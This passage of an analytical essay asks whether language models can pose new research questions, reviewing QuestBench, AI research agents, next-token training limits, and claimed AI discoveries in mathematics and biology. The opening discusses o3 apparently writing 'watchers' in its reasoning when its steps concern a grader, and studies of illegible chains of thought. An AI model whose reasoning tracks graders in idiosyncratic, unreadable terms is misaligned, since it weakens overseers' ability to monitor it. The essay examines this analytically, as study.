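If o3 writes "watchers" whenever its next steps concern a grader, and takes those steps because of the word, then the word has a different use from the one people gave it and, on the view that meaning is use, a different meaning. This case is harder for Koch's causal account, which relies on training to preserve the reference of the words in the training text. Human words can also change what they refer to without anyone intending it. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding.

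But other speakers took up the new use of "Madagascar" and could correct anyone who got it wrong. Wittgenstein thought that a rule needed this kind of custom. o3's reward depends only on its answers, so its use of "watchers" could shift again without anyone objecting, provided the answers stayed right.

The words in a model's written reasoning may also have no effect on its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct, and some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. By contrast, Jose (2025) reports in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that accuracy fell by 53 per cent when a model had to rely on only the readable parts of its reasoning. However, he found no correlation between readability and success across repeated attempts at the same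 question, and other researchers dispute how illegible the tested models' reasoning normally is.

A more direct test would replace "watchers" with another word partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If substituting "graders" barely changed the later steps but substituting "tourists" disrupted them, "watchers" would have a definite use that a reader could learn.

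## Evidence on asking questions and making discoveries

Even if "watchers" has a definite use in o3's reasoning, the model may never use language to work out what to ask. There is more evidence about how well models choose useful questions or reframe problems than about whether they pose new questions that people pursue, because most people who use models for research already have a question they want answered.

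### Finding the missing fact

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) built thousands of multiple-choice tests for *QuestBench* from problems that could be solved once one missing fact was supplied. The model had to choose the question that would supply that fact. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, nobody can work out how many she has now without asking how many she started with.

Some problems were school mathematics, some gave rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and some asked for the shortest way to restack blocks without giving all their positions. In tests between June 2024 and March 2025, the best models chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on school mathematics. The best score was 50 per cent on the logic problems, by o1-preview, and 47 per cent on the block problems, by one of Google's Gemini models.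 These scores are well above guessing, since the lists offered about 40 options on average. But a simple program that searched up to ten steps deep chose correctly on 99.8 per cent of the logic problems and 94 per cent of the block problems.

A model could fail because it can't tell what is missing or because it can't solve the problem even with all the facts. To separate these causes, the researchers supplied the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On the block problems, this usually raised the scores for asking, for example from 24 to 33 per cent for GPT-4o. On the logic problems, it changed the scores by about one point at most. So these models could often use a fact about Alice without being able to tell that they needed it. According to Gadamer, a genuine question starts with recognizing that one doesn't know, but on the block problems the models seldom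 answered "not sure" when they had that option.

All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also supplied all the questions, so the models only had to choose among them.

### When an approach stops working

A researcher whose experiments keep failing has to decide whether to improve the experiments or look at the problem differently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs and searching the web, handle this decision. They recruited the researchers behind two unpublished papers on machine learning, who wrote out a central research question from each paper without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then had six days to write its own paper on the question, with $3,000 worth of model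 use and additional computing power for experiments. The recruited researchers reviewed the result as they would a submission to a leading conference.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the kind of data given to a model has changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did the engineering well, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

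The agents started with ideas that the authors found similar to their own early approaches, but went wrong later. The agent working on detection tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly using small or artificial tests. It then changed the question and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none was possible. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

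Each agent could send its drafts to a separate model for review. The reviewing model never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and claiming less. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

The detective who saw the ninth cup had to be willing to give up her theory. These agents gave up theories readily, often before testing them properly, and they reported negative results honestly. But they didn't go back and design a stronger test, or find a different approach to the problem, while they still had most of their time and money. Only one agent changed its question, and it chose one that its weak experiments seemed to answer.

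This is the most direct evidence on reframing so far, but two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement or had just become stuck. When they repeated the detection task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it found real data to use. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

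### Why next-token training may discourage new combinations

Posing a new question is an open-ended task with many acceptable results. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that next-token prediction is a poor way to learn such tasks. One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of "sneakers" early, because it connects shoes with spies, but the word comes last in the text.

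They turned this into an artificial task, using a network in which each "parent" (like "sneakers") is connected to several "children" (like "shoes" and "spies"). The model trains on triplets that list two children and then the parent they share, and must then produce new triplets of the same kind. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then any two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, a model that does this has to learn only 5,000 parent-child links.

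Next-token training doesn't encourage that method. When the model predicts the parent, both children are already in its context, so it can get a low loss by finding what they have in common, without choosing a parent in advance. It then has to learn which second child can follow which first child, and there are about 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 such pairs. It can still learn the task, but it needs far more data.

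The researchers scored each model by counting the distinct outputs that followed the rule and did not appear in the training data, then dividing by the total number of outputs. Suppose a model produces 100 triplets, of which 60 are copies from the training data, 10 break the rule, and the other 30 include only 20 distinct triplets. Its score is 0.2. In most of the experiments, copying was the main reason for low scores after next-token training.

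The alternative was multi-token training, in which a model learns to predict every token of an answer without seeing the ones before it. Adding this to the training of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights raised its scores almost fivefold on the triplets and on a similar task, finding triangles in a network. Diffusion models, which start with a blank text and fill it in over several steps, also did up to five times as well as a next-token model of similar size. Multi-token training helped small transformers much less.

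These results support part of the critic's case, because they suggest a reason why predicting one token at a time could make originality harder to learn. But multi-token training also minimizes a cost function, so if it helps, the difficulty comes from what the function measures rather than from using a cost function at all.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty remains in large models. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data, and they did not test models that reason in steps or learn from rewards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose main training was next-token prediction, sometimes chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. The artificial tasks are also much easier than inventing a research question, since every acceptable output follows a rule the researchers chose. They deliberately left out creativity that changes the rules.

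### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to judge research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the language model system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts judged its ideas more novel than those of human researchers.

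An idea can seem novel and still lead nowhere, so the team next tested the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, either from an expert or from the language model, and reviewers judged the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the model's ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ideas. Novelty scores dropped by about one point for the model's ideas and hardly changed for the human ones.

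*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that the human lead in effectiveness after the research was not statistically reliable when the analysis counted each idea as one case. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but does not establish that people's ideas were better. The model dates from 2024, and the researchers set the topics for both it and the human experts.

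Before anyone had run the experiments, experts had to guess how well each idea would work, and they overrated the model's proposals. Developers who used such first impressions as a reward would be training models to write proposals that look promising. Using another language model as the judge would not obviously help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than experts do. A reward based on the finished research would be better, but it would be slow and expensive and would still miss questions whose importance becomes clear only years later.

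### Problems that mathematicians had already posed

The most impressive discoveries by AI systems so far are in mathematics, where a program can check an answer, so no one has to judge how promising it looks. But most of the reported results answer questions that people had already asked.

Paul Erdős was famous for posing mathematical problems as well as solving them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 of Erdős's problems, about half of them unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test for which Bloom picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026. The problems were available in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

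Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one by proof and one by finding a counterexample. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Its attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of problems solved by anyone had reached 17, many of them through a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

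This is strong evidence that language models can solve problems that mathematicians care about, and the fixed budget makes it clearer than the evidence in most company announcements. It is not evidence that they can pose such problems, because Bloom chose the problems himself and included only those whose solution would interest many people in the field. For a comparable test of posing problems, researchers could have a model propose conjectures and see which ones mathematicians choose to work on.

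OpenAI had made a similar announcement in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results by its model Astra, each on a long-standing open problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer Zvi points out that two less advanced models then proved one of the same results in ordinary chats, once people knew to ask for it. He suggests that the barrier is often asking the right question and letting the model work. If so, people made an important contribution to the achievement by choosing the problem. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, because anyone who repeats a published result already knows that the problem can be solved and which answer to prove.

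Scientific American reported that a key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Combining existing ideas in a way nobody had tried resembles finding the word that connects shoes with spies, though here the model used the connection for a specific purpose, as a step in a proof.

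### Who chose the 4,000 problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and include claimed advances on some of the best-known problems in mathematics. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, rather than having it find its own, and published the results it considered significant enough.

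The same report states that OpenAI had not published the prompts, but Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line from one telling the model to fully resolve the problem even if it was open. An instruction like that leaves little room for replying that the problem is badly put or that another would be more interesting. The model may have shown more initiative in the details. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include consequences of the main result as well as the result itself. If the model chose which consequences to prove, it was posing small problems of its own. Someone would have to compare the manuscripts with the prompts to find out.

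Dividing 722 by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because several manuscripts can come from one problem and OpenAI left out results it thought less significant. Still, the release was more informative than the August announcement. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* had criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many problems Astra had failed to solve or how much human guidance it had received.

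Mathematicians have so far checked only part of the collection. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that about 300 results had Lean proofs, and that some manuscripts contained meaningless explanations or repeated existing work. By late October, according to Zvi, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The results are still an achievement, because most of the manuscripts have not been withdrawn and a bad explanation doesn't make a correct proof wrong. But a paper that experts can't follow is less likely to suggest new questions to them.

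A proof checker can reward a model for proving a statement, but not for choosing one worth proving. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the August results that even after a proof passes Lean, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

Companies also have their own reasons for picking problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI then claimed to have solved one, and two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour of someone working on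 a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising research directions. Mathematicians would have little reason to keep these directions secret if AI systems could easily find equally promising ones themselves.

OpenAI's description of its research is consistent with this. In September 2026, the company announced that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that people still set its research priorities. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate how independently their models work, so this admission is more credible than the opposite claim would be. However, a company might choose to keep control of its priorities even if a model could suggest good ones.

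### The repeats beside an enzyme gene

The best candidate for a question that an AI system raised on its own comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short, repeating pieces of DNA next to a gene for one of these enzymes and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial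 defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. People wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

If that account is right, the repeats played much the same role as the ninth cup. Nobody had asked about this arrangement, and noticing it raised the question of what the system does, which Anthropic still can't answer. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, said that the repeats deserve further investigation. This is early evidence that other people may take up the question, although Anthropic released the comment.

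However, the agents had more help than the detective. Anthropic had set up the project to look for unfamiliar proteins in DNA data, so the general question came from people. Biologists also know that odd repeats can be important, because the discovery of CRISPR began with them, and a language model can learn this from what biologists have written. Recognizing that a familiar question applies in a new place is still a real contribution, and much good human research consists of that, but it is a smaller contribution than finding a kind of question that nobody had thought to ask.

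Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme involved in the discovery, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic presents only the enzyme's connection with the repeats and the unknown protein as new. A team at Stanford University independently described a comparable but distinct system.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a more serious challenge to the claim that Claude worked independently. A University of Copenhagen scientist, whose team had studied the system for four years, said that the team had told Claude about its work and that Anthropic's finding matched it. Anthropic has denied that this explains the discovery.

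Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the order of events alone. If the group's conversations had entered Claude's training data, or if someone had passed its ideas on in the instructions, the agents could have been following up a question that biologists in Copenhagen had already asked. The agents could also have found the repeats without help, because anyone who searched the right data could find the sequences. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators would need the agents' full instructions and logs, and a record of what Claude had learned from its users. Even if those records cleared Anthropic completely, the Copenhagen team would still have asked about the system years before the agents began searching.
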